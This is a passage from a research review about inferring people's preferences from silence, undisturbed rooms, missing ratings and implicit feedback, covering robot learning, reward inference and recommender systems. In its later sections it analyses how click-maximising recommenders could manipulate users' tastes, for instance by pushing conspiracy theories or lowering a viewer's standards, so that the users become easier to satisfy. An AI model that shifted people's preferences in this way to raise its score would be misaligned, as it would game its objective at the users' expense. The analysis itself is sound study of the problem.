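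The data were 876 corrections of a robot arm. The paper reports 120 participants, although the 2025 study it cites as the source reports 60. The researchers tested each method by using it to infer where the robot should have put the shape and to predict how soon the person would step in. The corrected paths were particularly good for finding the target. Assuming a steady decline was best for predicting when the person would step in, with an average error of 0.94 seconds in one set of tests, against 1.11 seconds for a rise followed by a fall. Combining the steady decline with the corrected paths worked well for both tasks and beat a version of MILE adapted for the comparison. The combination also worked about as well for people whose corrections it had not learned from.

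So the silence just before a correction does seem to be informative. But the researchers included only trials in which someone eventually intervened, so they already knew that the supervisor was watching and was willing to step in. When a trial passes without a correction, an observer can't easily distinguish a satisfied supervisor from one who has stopped paying attention. The researchers also did not test whether a robot that used these lessons would behave better or need fewer corrections.

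### Tasks with a known right answer

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the right answer. The dog should run towards the rat, and the red shape belongs in the red hole. Loftin and colleagues could therefore count the correct runs that a trainer ignored, and Wang and colleagues could identify mistakes that supervisors let pass. Participants were also teaching what the researchers had asked them to teach, so nobody needed to find out whether they cared about the outcome themselves.

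The methods therefore infer what a trainer wants the machine to do, which at best gets from silence to present preference. Even for that, they need some explicit reactions. If a trainer has never reacted to anything, her silence is equally consistent with her being a punishment-focused trainer whose dog is always right or a reward-focused trainer whose dog is always wrong. I-SABL can't tell which she is until she rewards or punishes something.

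People teaching a robot at home have no list of right answers, and some tasks have more than one. In the Pac-Man study, programs learned better from human teachers than from an automatic critic that judged every move against one winning strategy. Cederborg and colleagues suggest this may be because people didn't discourage other ways of winning. A robot that assumed there was only one right way to load a dishwasher could take its owner's silence as approval of one particular way, when she would have accepted several others.

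More explicit feedback would settle much of this, but it would not settle what the trainer would want on reflection. Suppose the retired bus driver has a thermostat that learns from her leaving it alone, and that she can override with one large button. If she never presses the button, the thermostat's programmers can reasonably conclude that the temperature is good enough for her now, but she may just have got used to the cold.

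## A household robot that reads wishes from an undisturbed room

A robot on its first day in a home has not yet seen its owner press a button or take over the controls, but it can see the room. People act on their surroundings before the robot arrives, so the surroundings already reflect some of what they want. If a vase has stood for years in the middle of a busy hallway, the people who live there have presumably been stepping around it. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) were the first to state this idea formally, in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*.

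The idea addresses a common gap in instructions. An owner who sends a robot to the far door forgets to add "don't break the vase", because nobody in the house ever breaks it. Engineers could penalise the robot for changing anything, but then it would also avoid changes the owner would welcome.

### Adding up the possible histories

The method tries to find a reward function, which here means a set of weights on features of the room, such as the number of broken vases or whether someone is standing on the carpet. It works as follows:

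1. Take a candidate set of weights, perhaps a penalty for broken vases and nothing for carpets.
2. Work out how a person with those weights would probably act. She usually does what suits her best and sometimes slips, as in the Boltzmann model behind reward models.
3. Consider every history of a given length that ends with the room as it is now, and add up their probabilities.
4. Adjust the weights to make that total larger, and repeat.
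5. Combine the final weights with the owner's explicit instruction, and plan a route.

In symbols, with $w$ for the weights and $h$ for a history that ends in the observed room,

$$P(\text{room}\mid w)=\sum_{h}P(h\mid w)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alice, the owner, has crossed the room ten times. Each time she could pass the vase on the left or right, or walk straight through it and break it. If she doesn't care about the vase, she takes each route a third of the time. If she does, she goes left 48% of the time, right 48% and through it 4%. The vase survives in 1,024 possible histories, whose probabilities add up to 1.7% if she doesn't care and 66% if she does, so the intact vase is about 38 times as likely if she cares. Each crossing adds evidence because it gave Alice a new chance to break the vase, whereas the landlord learned little more from ten months without a letter than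 from one.

If the carpet looks the same whether or not anyone has walked on it, the room contains no evidence about whether she minds people walking on it.

### The test rooms

Shah and colleagues tested the method on small grids. They gave the robot the exact rules of each grid and a hand-picked list of features, which a robot in a real home would not have. They compared this robot with three others: one that followed its instruction literally, one that also avoided changing the listed features, and one that avoided making other situations harder to reach.

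| Task | Instruction only | Avoids changes | Keeps situations reachable | Infers from the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a door without breaking a vase | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Reach a door without stepping on a moving toy train | Failed | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Harvest apples, with no instruction | Failed | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
| Keep the train in batteries, as instructed | Succeeded | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeded |
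| Keep the train in batteries, with no instruction to | Failed | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
| Reach a door without breaking a vase that Alice never went near | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded | Failed |

In the apple test, the only clue was two apples in a basket that started out empty. In the battery test, one of two batteries was gone and the train was running. The method inferred both that Alice wanted the train to run and that she disliked batteries, because there was almost no way to tell the two apart from the state of the room. The mistake did no harm in the test, but it could do harm in a house where someone was saving the last battery for a smoke alarm.

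The final failure matters most for inferring values from silence. Alice's route never took her near the vase, so it would have survived whether she cared about it or not. The method gave the vase a weight close to zero, and the robot walked through it. When the researchers withheld Alice's starting point and had the method treat every starting point as equally likely, the robot avoided the vase, because from some of those points Alice would have had to go around it. The robot behaved better only because the inference included chances to break the vase that Alice never had.

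Someone also has to give the method an estimate of how long Alice has been acting. If the estimate is too long, the intact vase becomes stronger evidence that she cares about vases, but the two apples become evidence that she hardly cares about apples, since she would have had time to pick many more.

### Working backwards from a snapshot

Because nobody could list every possible history of a real kitchen, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) sampled histories instead in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*. They trained neural networks to estimate what the person had just done to reach a given situation, and what the situation had been before that. Their method works backwards for several steps, then simulates forwards from the estimated starting point using the current weights. If the vase is intact in the backward histories but broken in the forward ones, the method lowers the weight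 on broken vases.

The tests used simulated bodies, not homes. From one snapshot, which included the speed of each joint, a simulated cheetah learned to balance on its front leg fairly well, though it sometimes fell over. A cruder method, which rewarded any resemblance to the snapshot, was much better at making the cheetah run backwards (12,443 points against 5,730). But it scored only 6 out of 1,000 at balancing a pole, compared with 303 for the full method. So reconstructing the past helps with some tasks and not others. The snapshots also came from programs already trained to perform the skill, so they clearly showed what the robot ought to copy.

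A home gives no such guarantee. Lindner and colleagues mention a man called Bob whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, and a robot can't tell from the mess how tidy he wants the room to be. They also point out that their method assumes one person shaped the room. In a shared flat, the state of the kitchen may be a compromise that neither resident likes.

Several later methods use more than one snapshot. *Visual Preference Inference* (2024) works from sequences of images showing objects as they are moved around a table. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) combines a vague instruction, such as "Prepare an apple", with a few recordings of earlier behaviour. But watching people act doesn't remove the ambiguity. In a test from *PREDICT* (2024), simulated users pick up objects they like, but also objects they have no feelings about if these lie on the shortest path. Anyone who sees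 only what a user collected could therefore think the user likes an object that was just on the way.

### Which responses did she have?

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put undisturbed rooms, ratings, corrections and off switches into one framework. They treat each as a choice from a set of possible responses. The choice is "reward-rational" because the person tends to pick the response that serves her best, and "implicit" because usually nobody shows her the list. If $C$ is the set of responses and $r(c)$ is the value to her of what response $c$ leads to, she picks $c$ with probability

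$$P(c\mid r,C)=\frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c'\in C}e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means that she chooses the best response more reliably.

To use the formula, an engineer has to specify what each response leads to. If a person presses the off switch, the robot stops where it is, and if they do nothing, it finishes what it was about to do. Leaving the switch alone therefore counts as choosing the robot's plan over a standstill. For a room, the options are all the states that people could have brought about by now. If a carpet beside a paved path shows no wear, people have probably been avoiding the carpet.

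The sum in the denominator runs over everything the robot's designers think the person could have done. The dog trainers' silence was informative because they could have rewarded or punished the dog instead. Suppose a robot vacuums a woman's flat at six every morning. She either likes the clean floor, which makes the vacuuming worth 2 to her, or hates the noise, which makes it worth −2. Switching the robot off is worth 0, and $\beta$ is 1. She then leaves it running 88% of the time if she likes the vacuuming and 12% if she hates it. If the robot starts by treating both possibilities as equally likely, one morning when she leaves it running raises the probability that she likes the vacuuming to 88%, and three such mornings raise it to 99.8%.

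But the switch is on the underside of the robot, and she can't bend down. She could only do nothing, so the probability of that response was 100% whichever way she felt. Her silence therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the correct estimate after three mornings is still 50%. A robot that assumes she could have objected becomes more confident every day, even though it has no new evidence of what she wants.

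Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that designers may get an implicit set wrong. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied the effects of such errors in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their opening example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping is all she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered a cheaper, larger packet concludes that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

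They then simulated people crossing grids that contained lava, and measured how much reward a robot lost by assuming the wrong set of options. The median loss was zero, because the robot often chose the same plan it would have chosen with the right set. The average loss was 0.23 when the robot's set included all the person's real options plus a better one she lacked. It was 2.06, with a maximum of 24.7, when the robot's set also left out some of her real options. In the worst cases, the person had only bad routes and took the least bad. Because the robot's set left out the other bad routes, it compared her route only with better ones and concluded that she liked long routes through lava.

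If an observer assumes that Jayamma could have had equal pay at the brick kiln, and overlooks that she might have ended up with no work at all, they will likewise conclude that she likes being underpaid.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming a person has many options, which makes the worst case less likely. That seems sensible for a robot that might overlook something a person could do. It doesn't help with the woman who can't reach the switch, because the robot's mistake there is assuming she has an option she doesn't have.

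### The unused high shelf

A new robot finds a box of watercolours on a high shelf, under a layer of dust. The resident may not want to paint. She may want to and be unable to reach the box. Or she may have wanted to, found that she couldn't reach it, and stopped wanting to, which would be an adaptive preference. The robot also has to consider that she wants the paints and can reach them. Suppose it starts with the probabilities in the second column:

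| Explanation | Before looking | Chance that the box is dusty | After looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the paints and can reach them | 40% | 5% | 3% |
| Doesn't want them | 30% | 95% | 48% |
| Wants them and can't reach them | 20% | 95% | 32% |
| Stopped wanting them because she couldn't reach them | 10% | 95% | 16% |

The dust almost rules out the first explanation. The odds among the other three were 3 to 2 to 1 before the robot looked, and they haven't changed, because each explanation predicts dust equally well. Another year of dust wouldn't change them either. The differences among these three in the last column come entirely from the invented starting probabilities.

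The robot could look for other clues. If it measured her reach and found the shelf well within it, the last two explanations would become unlikely. Worn brushes would suggest that she once painted, but they wouldn't show whether she misses painting or no longer thinks about it.

The method of Shah and colleagues handles some of this. If its model of the flat correctly puts the shelf out of her reach, she leaves the box alone in every possible history, so the method rightly infers nothing about paints, as with the distant vase. If the model wrongly puts the shelf within her reach, the method treats the dust as evidence that she isn't interested. In either case, it can't arrive at the last explanation, that she wanted to paint in March but no longer did by November, because it gives a person one set of weights for her whole history.

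Letting the weights change wouldn't be enough. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that reward learning in practice captures people's current cognitive states, which mix their preferences with beliefs, biases and passing urges. A method that correctly recorded her lack of interest in November would still not show whether it came from reflection or from the height of the shelf.

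The robot can learn more by putting the box on the table. Suppose that 90% of people who want paints use them within a week, compared with 10% of people who never wanted them or have stopped wanting them. If the box is still closed after a week, she probably never wanted the paints, but the odds of that against her having stopped wanting them are still 3 to 1. Now suppose she starts painting six months later, and that this is six times as likely if she had adapted. The odds become 2 to 1 in favour of adaptation. This is Elster's reversal test, though she may have adapted to the new arrangement, as the bus driver may have with her heating.

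### Many minds behind the same behaviour

When the robot reasoned about the paints, it assumed that people tend to use things they want and can reach. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone can't justify assumptions of this kind. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what she values, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both parts.

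Any reward function fits any behaviour if the observer may choose the planner freely, because one possible planner ignores the reward and produces exactly that behaviour. The proof is that short. More observation doesn't help, since the argument already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, including one with the paints on the table. All of these pairs fit the resident perfectly:

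| What she values | How she pursues it | Reading of the untouched paints |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | She acts as she does regardless | They show nothing about her wishes |
| Doing exactly what she does | She always picks the best act available | She values leaving them alone |
| Not doing what she does | She always picks the worst act available | She hates leaving them alone |
| Comfort, company, painting and so on | Sensibly, with ordinary human failings | It depends on her reach and her history |
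| The exact opposite of all that | By pursuing the opposite of what she values | The reverse of the reading above |

The natural response is to prefer the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and argued that this doesn't help:

1. Anyone who has a pair that fits can recover the behaviour in one short step, by running the planner on the reward. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
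2. Anyone who has the behaviour can build each of the first three pairs from it with a few extra lines of code. So those pairs are about as simple as a pair can be.
3. Two minus signs, one on the reward and one in the planner, turn the sensible pair into its opposite. The two are therefore almost equally simple.
4. The sensible pair is probably longer than the first three, because it has to specify every human bias in detail. It would have to say, for example, why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

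The first three steps hold for any programming language in which these conversions are short. The fourth is a conjecture, and it is open to doubt because a sensible description of a person can be very long and still be the shortest way to produce her behaviour, which is also complicated. An argument similar to the one for the fourth step would seem to show that simplicity can't help physicists separate the laws of nature from the universe's initial conditions, and most people think it can. The third step holds even if this objection is right. If the sensible pair is the simplest of all, its opposite is still only slightly longer, by an amount that depends on the programming language, so the difference in length is a poor basis for deciding whether someone wants her paints or wants to be rid of them.

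Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a poker game. Alice has a full house and must call or fold against Bob, who can beat her only if he holds one particular pair of cards. She calls. She may want his money and think the odds favor her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the winning cards. The two motives rank winning and losing in opposite order but lead to the same call. Examining how she reached her decision could show which motive she had, if we could tell which of her thoughts were about the cards and which were about Bob.

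### Assumptions that narrow the field

People constantly interpret each other's behaviour, and their interpretations often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about what others are likely to value and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They see their result as a reason to look for a small set of such assumptions, not to give up.

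Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested assumptions that might let an observer infer what a person wants even when she plans badly. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Nobody concludes that she wanted to miss it. They first assumed that a person plans the same way in similar situations. This rules out many strange planners, but it doesn't distinguish someone who is good at getting what she wants from someone who wants the opposite and is bad at getting it. So they also assumed either that the person is reasonably good at getting what she wants or that the observer already knows what she wants in some of the situations.

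With these assumptions, a program could learn a simulated person's biases along with her values, and this sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong bias. But the program planned with a neural network that only approximated good planning, and its errors outweighed the benefit. The researchers concluded that robots will need some built-in knowledge of human biases for the foreseeable future. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example of how useful such knowledge can be. A rational person avoids a dangerous hole whatever the rewards near it are worth, so her route doesn't show which one she prefers. An over-optimistic person risks the hole to reach the larger reward, so an observer who knows she is over-optimistic can tell which one she prefers.

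None of these assumptions is enough to detect adaptation. The assumption that people are good at getting what they want is even misleading, because it makes a resident who leaves the paints untouched on the table look like someone who never cared for them. The robot needs an assumption about how values change over time, namely that a person doesn't come to value something less merely because it has moved out of her reach.

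Armstrong and Mindermann come close to this in an appendix on manipulation. They consider a person who acts one way when left alone and another way after a machine has interfered with her. On one reading, she is rational throughout and values different things in the two situations. On another, her values stay the same, but her behaviour after the interference no longer serves them. Both readings predict everything she does. If we replace the machine with a high shelf, then on the first reading she lost interest in painting, and on the second she still values it but has stopped acting on it.

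Under the new assumption, the robot can treat some evidence as a sign of adaptation. If she painted every week until someone moved the box to the shelf, lost interest within a few months, and learned nothing about painting in between, the move probably caused her loss of interest, and her considered values may still include painting. Without the assumption, the robot can conclude from the same record only that her preference changed between spring and autumn.

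But the assumption isn't true of everyone. The wheelchair basketball player who is glad to have lost the wish to run has changed what he values, even though the change began with a lost option. The assumption therefore needs an exception for changes that a person would endorse on reflection, and the robot can't tell from the state of a room whether the resident would endorse hers. It could ask whether she would like the paints on the table, but that would only identify someone who still wants them, as with the landlord's offer to restore the heat.

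## Recommender systems: unrated items and changing tastes

An engineer who wants to know whether a resident would use her paints can have the robot put them on the table. A music service has the same question about thousands of songs for every listener. It relies on a recommender system, a program that predicts what each user will like and chooses what to show her, but most of the ratings the program could learn from don't exist. *Matrix Completion under Low-Rank Missing Mechanism* (2018) analyses a Yahoo! data set of 15,400 users and 1,000 songs in which 97.6% of the possible ratings are missing.

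The usual method predicts each missing rating from the ratings of people with similar tastes. This works well only if the songs people rated are representative of the songs they didn't.

### Songs people chose to rate and songs drawn at random

In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, first presented in 2007, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) tested whether the ratings users leave out are missing at random. In August and September 2006 they invited American users of LaunchCast, Yahoo!'s internet radio service, to each rate ten songs drawn at random from a list of 1,000. Listeners could play a thirty-second clip of each song before giving it one to five stars. The researchers compared these ratings with those the same people had given during ordinary use. Their main analysis covers 5,400 listeners with at least ten such earlier ratings.

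Four- and five-star ratings were several times rarer among the random songs. Listeners hadn't become harsher, since in about 1,700 cases someone had rated the same song in both settings, and the two ratings agreed well. The difference came from which songs had ratings at all. Using 400 of the listeners, the researchers estimated how likely a rating was to appear in the ordinary data, given what the listener thought of the song:

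| Listener's opinion | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that her rating appears | 1.4% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 6.3% | 22.5% |

A song a listener loved was 16 times as likely to have a rating as one she hated. Yet 78% of listeners said they rate songs they hate "very often", compared with 94% for songs they love and 37% for songs they feel neutral about. Hated songs probably lack ratings mainly because LaunchCast adjusted to its listeners and seldom played songs they hated. If so, most of the missing ratings aren't silence in the strict sense, because the listener never had a chance to rate the song.

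A missing rating is therefore weak evidence of whether a listener likes a song. If she is equally likely to love or hate it, learning that she hasn't rated it lowers the chance that she loves it only from 50% to 44%. The ratings that do appear are more misleading, because they make people look much easier to please than they are.

Statisticians distinguish three ways data can go missing. If a listener tosses a coin before each song to decide whether to rate it, her ratings are missing completely at random. If she stops rating for the day after giving three songs one star, they are missing at random, which means the chance of a gap depends only on ratings we can see. If she leaves songs unrated because she finds them dull, they are missing not at random, since the chance of a gap depends on the missing rating itself. Engineers can usually ignore the gaps in the first two cases and still get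 unbiased estimates, but not in the third. They may not notice the bias, because they normally test their predictions on ratings from the same skewed collection.

Marlin and colleagues used the random songs for a fairer test. They trained two versions of a model on ordinary ratings and used them to predict ratings of the random songs. The version that ignored missing ratings was off by 1.21 stars on average, and the version that used the chances in the table was off by 0.71. Much of the improvement disappeared when the researchers had the model adjust those chances using the ordinary ratings, even though it started from the good estimates. The adjusted model tended to treat nearly every missing rating as a two.

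### Inverse propensity weighting

A simpler correction is inverse propensity weighting, where "propensity" means the chance that a rating appears. Suppose a listener would like 20 of 100 songs and dislike the other 80. She rates half of the songs she likes and 5% of those she dislikes, giving 10 favourable ratings and 4 unfavourable ones. Based on those 14 ratings, she seems to like 71% of the songs.

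To correct this, an engineer weights each rating by one over its chance of appearing. A favourable rating had a chance of one-half, so it counts as 2 songs, and an unfavourable one had a chance of one in twenty, so it counts as 20. In general, if $y_i$ is 1 for a song she liked and 0 for one she disliked, and $p_i$ is the chance that her rating appears, the estimate is

$$\frac{\sum_{i\,\text{rated}} y_i/p_i}{\sum_{i\,\text{rated}} 1/p_i}=\frac{10\times 2}{10\times 2+4\times 20}=20\%$$

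which is the true figure.

To estimate the chances for five-star songs, for example, Marlin and colleagues divided how often listeners both heard a song and rated it five stars by how often listeners gave five stars to the random songs. This requires a random sample, which costs money and makes people listen to music they don't want. Without one, engineers usually predict the chances from what they know about users and songs. This information does help, since the share of missing ratings in the Yahoo! data runs from 35% for some users to 99% for others. But the chances also depend on the listener's opinion of the song, which is unknown when the rating is missing.

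If the engineer is wrong about how often the listener rates songs, the estimate will be wrong too. Suppose she really rates 5% of the songs she dislikes, which gives an estimate of 20%. The estimate rises to 33% if the engineer believes she rates 10% of them, and falls to 11% if the engineer believes she rates 2.5%. Even with the correct chances, the estimate can be off by luck, because it depends heavily on just four ratings of disliked songs. If she happens to rate six instead, it falls to 14%. And if the service never plays her any opera, weighting can't correct for that, because there are no opera ratings to weight.

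The doubly robust estimator, a partial safeguard, fills in each missing rating with a prediction, then uses the weighted real ratings to correct the predictions' average error. The result is unbiased if either the predictions or the estimated chances of each item being rated are right. If both are wrong, it can be worse than prediction or weighting alone.

### Clicks, copies and skips

Many systems collect no stars at all and learn from implicit feedback, the signals people give without anyone asking for their judgement. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, apply corrections of this kind to reward models, using the example of a user who copies a chatbot's answer. They assume that she copies it only if she likes it and is also disposed to act. That puts every answer into one of four groups:

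| | Disposed to act | Not disposed to act |
|---|---|---|
| Likes the answer | Copies it | No copy |
| Dislikes the answer | No copy | No copy |

Three of the four groups leave the same record, so the data contain no definite sign of dislike. How much we can infer from a missing copy depends on the kind of question. Suppose that 60% of people like an answer and that no one else copies it. If the answer states a fact, and 90% of those who like it would paste it into a document, there is only a 13% chance that someone who didn't copy it likes it. If the answer is small talk, and 10% of those who like it would copy it, the chance is 57%, close to the original 60%.

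Their method, ImplicitRM, estimates the chance that people like an answer and the chance that they act. It uses these estimates to calculate the probability that each uncopied answer belongs to each group, uses those probabilities to update the estimates, and repeats. Wang and colleagues prove that the reward model is unbiased if the group probabilities are right.

That condition may well not hold. Suppose people copy an answer 18% of the time. Perhaps 60% like it and 30% of those copy it, or 30% like it and 60% of those copy it. The recorded copies are equally probable in both cases, so they can't show on their own which is true. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of separating what people value from how they pursue it has the same structure.

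The method still did well in tests. Wang and colleagues took three collections of answers that already had explicit ratings, hid the ratings, and simulated who would copy what. The table gives the share of the variation in the true ratings that each method accounted for, where 1 would be perfect:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every uncopied answer as disliked | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
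| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Doubly robust estimator | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Best of the other rivals | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

The two standard corrections need definite dislikes, so the researchers counted uncopied answers as disliked. As a result, the corrections barely helped and sometimes hurt. ImplicitRM's advantage was largest when few satisfied people copied anything. But the tests used simulated users, whose chance of copying an answer depended only on whether they approved of it. The simulation therefore left out the difference that motivated the method, which was whether the answer was a fact or small talk. The "true" ratings in UltraFeedback also came from GPT-4, not people.

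### When the system moves the taste

Even a perfect correction of this kind recovers only what people like now. Suppose the music service plays the listener mostly soft ballads for a year, and by the end she likes 60 of the 100 songs instead of 20. Correct weights will then give 60%, which is accurate about her present preference but doesn't show how she came to have it. If wants adapt without limit, as Elster supposes in his critique of utilitarianism, every policy ends up satisfying them, and a recommender can itself cause the adaptation.

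Micah Carroll and colleagues treat this formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Engineers normally train a system against one fixed reward function. In this model the reward function depends on the person's cognitive state $\theta$, which covers her preferences, beliefs and moods, and the system's action $a$ can change that state along with the state of the world $s$:

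$$P(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

The same action can then earn a different score depending on which $\theta$ does the scoring.

In a hypothetical example, a viewer's satisfaction with an evening of films is 10 minus the amount by which their quality falls short of what she wants. She wants quality 8, but the service currently has only quality 3. It could spend the first evening looking for better films to show her on the second, or it could fill the first evening with clips that get her used to less, so that by the second she wants only quality 3.

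| | First evening | Second evening | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds better films | Wants 8, gets 3: scores 5 | Wants 8, gets 8: scores 10 | 15 |
| Lowers her wants | Wants 8, gets 3: scores 5 | Wants 3, gets 3: scores 10 | 15 |

A system that adds up her satisfaction each evening would score the first plan no higher than the second. If the better films had been of quality 7, it would have scored the second plan higher.

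Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained with reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time have this objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. He hates the first one, which scores −100, but it changes him so that he gives each later one +100, and the total is positive by the third.

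Most readers will say only Bob's original preferences should count. But suppose the system plays him jazz instead. He hates the first record, and hearing it makes him love the rest. The numbers are the same, yet many people would now say his later preferences should count. As the paper points out, the mathematics alone can't determine which of his preferences is the right standard.

Shortening the period over which a system adds up its score doesn't reliably help. If it looked only one step ahead, it wouldn't show Bob conspiracy theories, because the first one loses points. But it would favour clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the user's trust later. A system that looked further ahead would account for that loss of trust, and the paper reports that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

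In the paper, a system influences someone if her reward function develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. A service could estimate this influence for its users as a group by giving a random half its usual recommendations and the other half an unpersonalised selection. After a year, it could ask everyone to rate the same set of songs, chosen at random as in Marlin and colleagues' study. A difference in ratings between the two groups would show that the recommendations had changed people's tastes, but not whether the change was for the better.

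### The earlier preference or the later one?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement a system should serve, and find a fault in each:

| Standard | Attraction | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| What she wants at each moment | She is the one living through that moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| What she wants at the end | Hindsight is often wiser | Permits any influence that she ends up approving |
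| What she wanted at the start | Should give no reason to change her | Can lock her into wants she would have outgrown |
| What she would have wanted without the system | Allows for natural growth | The system can't help her grow beyond that |
| What she wants at each moment, with no influence allowed | Rules out manipulation | May leave the system with almost nothing it can do |
| What she wants now, ignoring the future | Gives no reward for plans to change her later | Clickbait |
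| One privileged set of wants | Correct if the choice is right | Somebody has to choose it |
| Whatever every self she could become rates at least as highly as having no system | Harms none of them | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

In the viewer's case, the first standard rates the two plans equally. By her original wants, finding better films scores 15 and lowering her wants scores 10. By her wants at the end of each plan, finding better films still scores 15, but lowering her wants scores 20, because she no longer sees anything wrong with the first evening either.

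The last standard also favours finding better films. A viewer who wants only quality 3 is no worse off with quality 8, so neither version of her would object. The standard doesn't help with Bob, because his two selves want opposite things and every conspiracy theory makes one of them worse off.

The original wants can also be a bad guide. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet, though he knows it might not make him happy. Once he becomes one, he hates it. An assistant that serves his original ambition will push him to become a poet and remain one, however miserable he is.

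These examples show only that each standard can fail, not how often it does or how far real recommenders shift what people want. Carroll and colleagues also assume throughout that the system knows people's reward functions exactly. That assumption makes the result stronger on the question of which preference should count, because even perfect knowledge of what a person wants at every moment doesn't determine the answer.

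Considered value would be one example of the privileged standard. Its advantage over a company's favourite version of the user is that she can in principle dispute it. But neither a click nor a missing rating identifies it, and Derek's case shows that someone could pursue it faithfully and still end up in a situation she hates.

### Khosrowi and Beck on welfare

The table presupposes that a recommender should satisfy some set of preferences. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue that research on recommenders hasn't justified this assumption. Researchers commonly describe their systems as estimating users' preferences in order to recommend things that are good for them. This amounts to a moral justification, that recommendations are good because they raise users' welfare by satisfying their preferences. Khosrowi and Beck find no coherent account in the field of how choice, preference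 and welfare are related, only loose references to economic theories that behavioural scientists and philosophers have since undermined.

The criticism also applies to the statistical corrections. When Wang and colleagues call a reward model unbiased, they mean that it is right on average about which answers people prefer, not that those answers do people any good.

People's continued use of a service they are free to leave doesn't prove that they benefit from it, though a company might argue that it does. Some direct evidence against that argument comes from a randomised study before the 2018 American elections. People who deactivated their Facebook accounts, which they had presumably been using by choice, reported greater well-being. They also reported following the news less and holding less polarised views. The study tested leaving Facebook altogether, so it doesn't show that the recommendations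 were to blame.

### Kanwal and Tran's limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), who cite the Facebook study, think in *Constructive Alignment* that it is hopeless to try to keep systems from influencing what people want. They think people form preferences partly by interacting with tools and media, so any design will shape them. They also think preferences come in layers: passing wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. They object that following the last standard in the table will usually mean doing nothing, and propose regulating the influence instead.

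A system would aim at the user's well-being over the whole course of their interaction, within limits on how it may change her. One limit is inner coherence. If $D_t$ measures how far her layers of preference conflict at time $t$, the total must stay below some tolerance:

$$\sum_t \gamma^t D_t\le\varepsilon$$

where $\gamma$ is at most 1 and can give less weight to distant conflicts. A service that keeps someone scrolling at midnight when she means to be a person who reads would use up this allowance quickly. Another limit is reflective endorsement: looking back from the end, she must not be too dissatisfied with how things went.

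Measuring and limiting influence is more practical than trying to abolish it, but adaptation can satisfy both limits. If the midnight scroller gives up on being a reader, her wants and her identity stop conflicting. The viewer who has learned to want quality 3 will look back on both evenings without complaint, so the second limit has the same fault as judging by what she wants at the end. Kanwal and Tran also call for a bound on manipulation, which would have to rule out such cases, but nobody can set that bound without already knowing which changes are illegitimate.

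### Telling moral change from noise

Some changes in what people choose aren't changes in preference. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, such as the number of dependent children, years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them appeared twice in every session. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

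People departed from their own usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and more often when the patients' advantages were evenly balanced. These departures could be mistakes rather than changes in values. A person with a fixed view who made a mistake one time in ten would fall within that range.

But some of the change looked like more than random slips. The researchers fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session, and the models from two sessions tended to agree less when the sessions were further apart (the correlation between agreement and the gap was −0.12). Random slips alone wouldn't produce that trend, though growing boredom might.

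Keswani and colleagues then split people at the median on both measures, the consistency of their repeated answers and the stability of their fitted models:

| | Stable model | Unstable model |
|---|---|---|
| More consistent answers | 147 people | 49 people |
| Less consistent answers | 55 people | 153 people |

In the top row, people relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Their choices fit two explanations. They may have worked out what mattered to them, so that a system should follow their later answers, or they may have tired of weighing eight features, which would make their earlier answers the better guide. People in the bottom right group kept changing how much weight they gave to each feature. Neural networks trained on a person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the top left group, and their predictions for this group tended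 to get worse over time.

Participants were laypeople making hypothetical decisions over two weeks, and nobody was trying to influence them. The problem is harder for a recommender system. When a listener stops playing jazz, she may be busy, she may have grown tired of it, or the service may have stopped offering her any good jazz. A system that simply gives more weight to recent choices will treat all three cases the same way.

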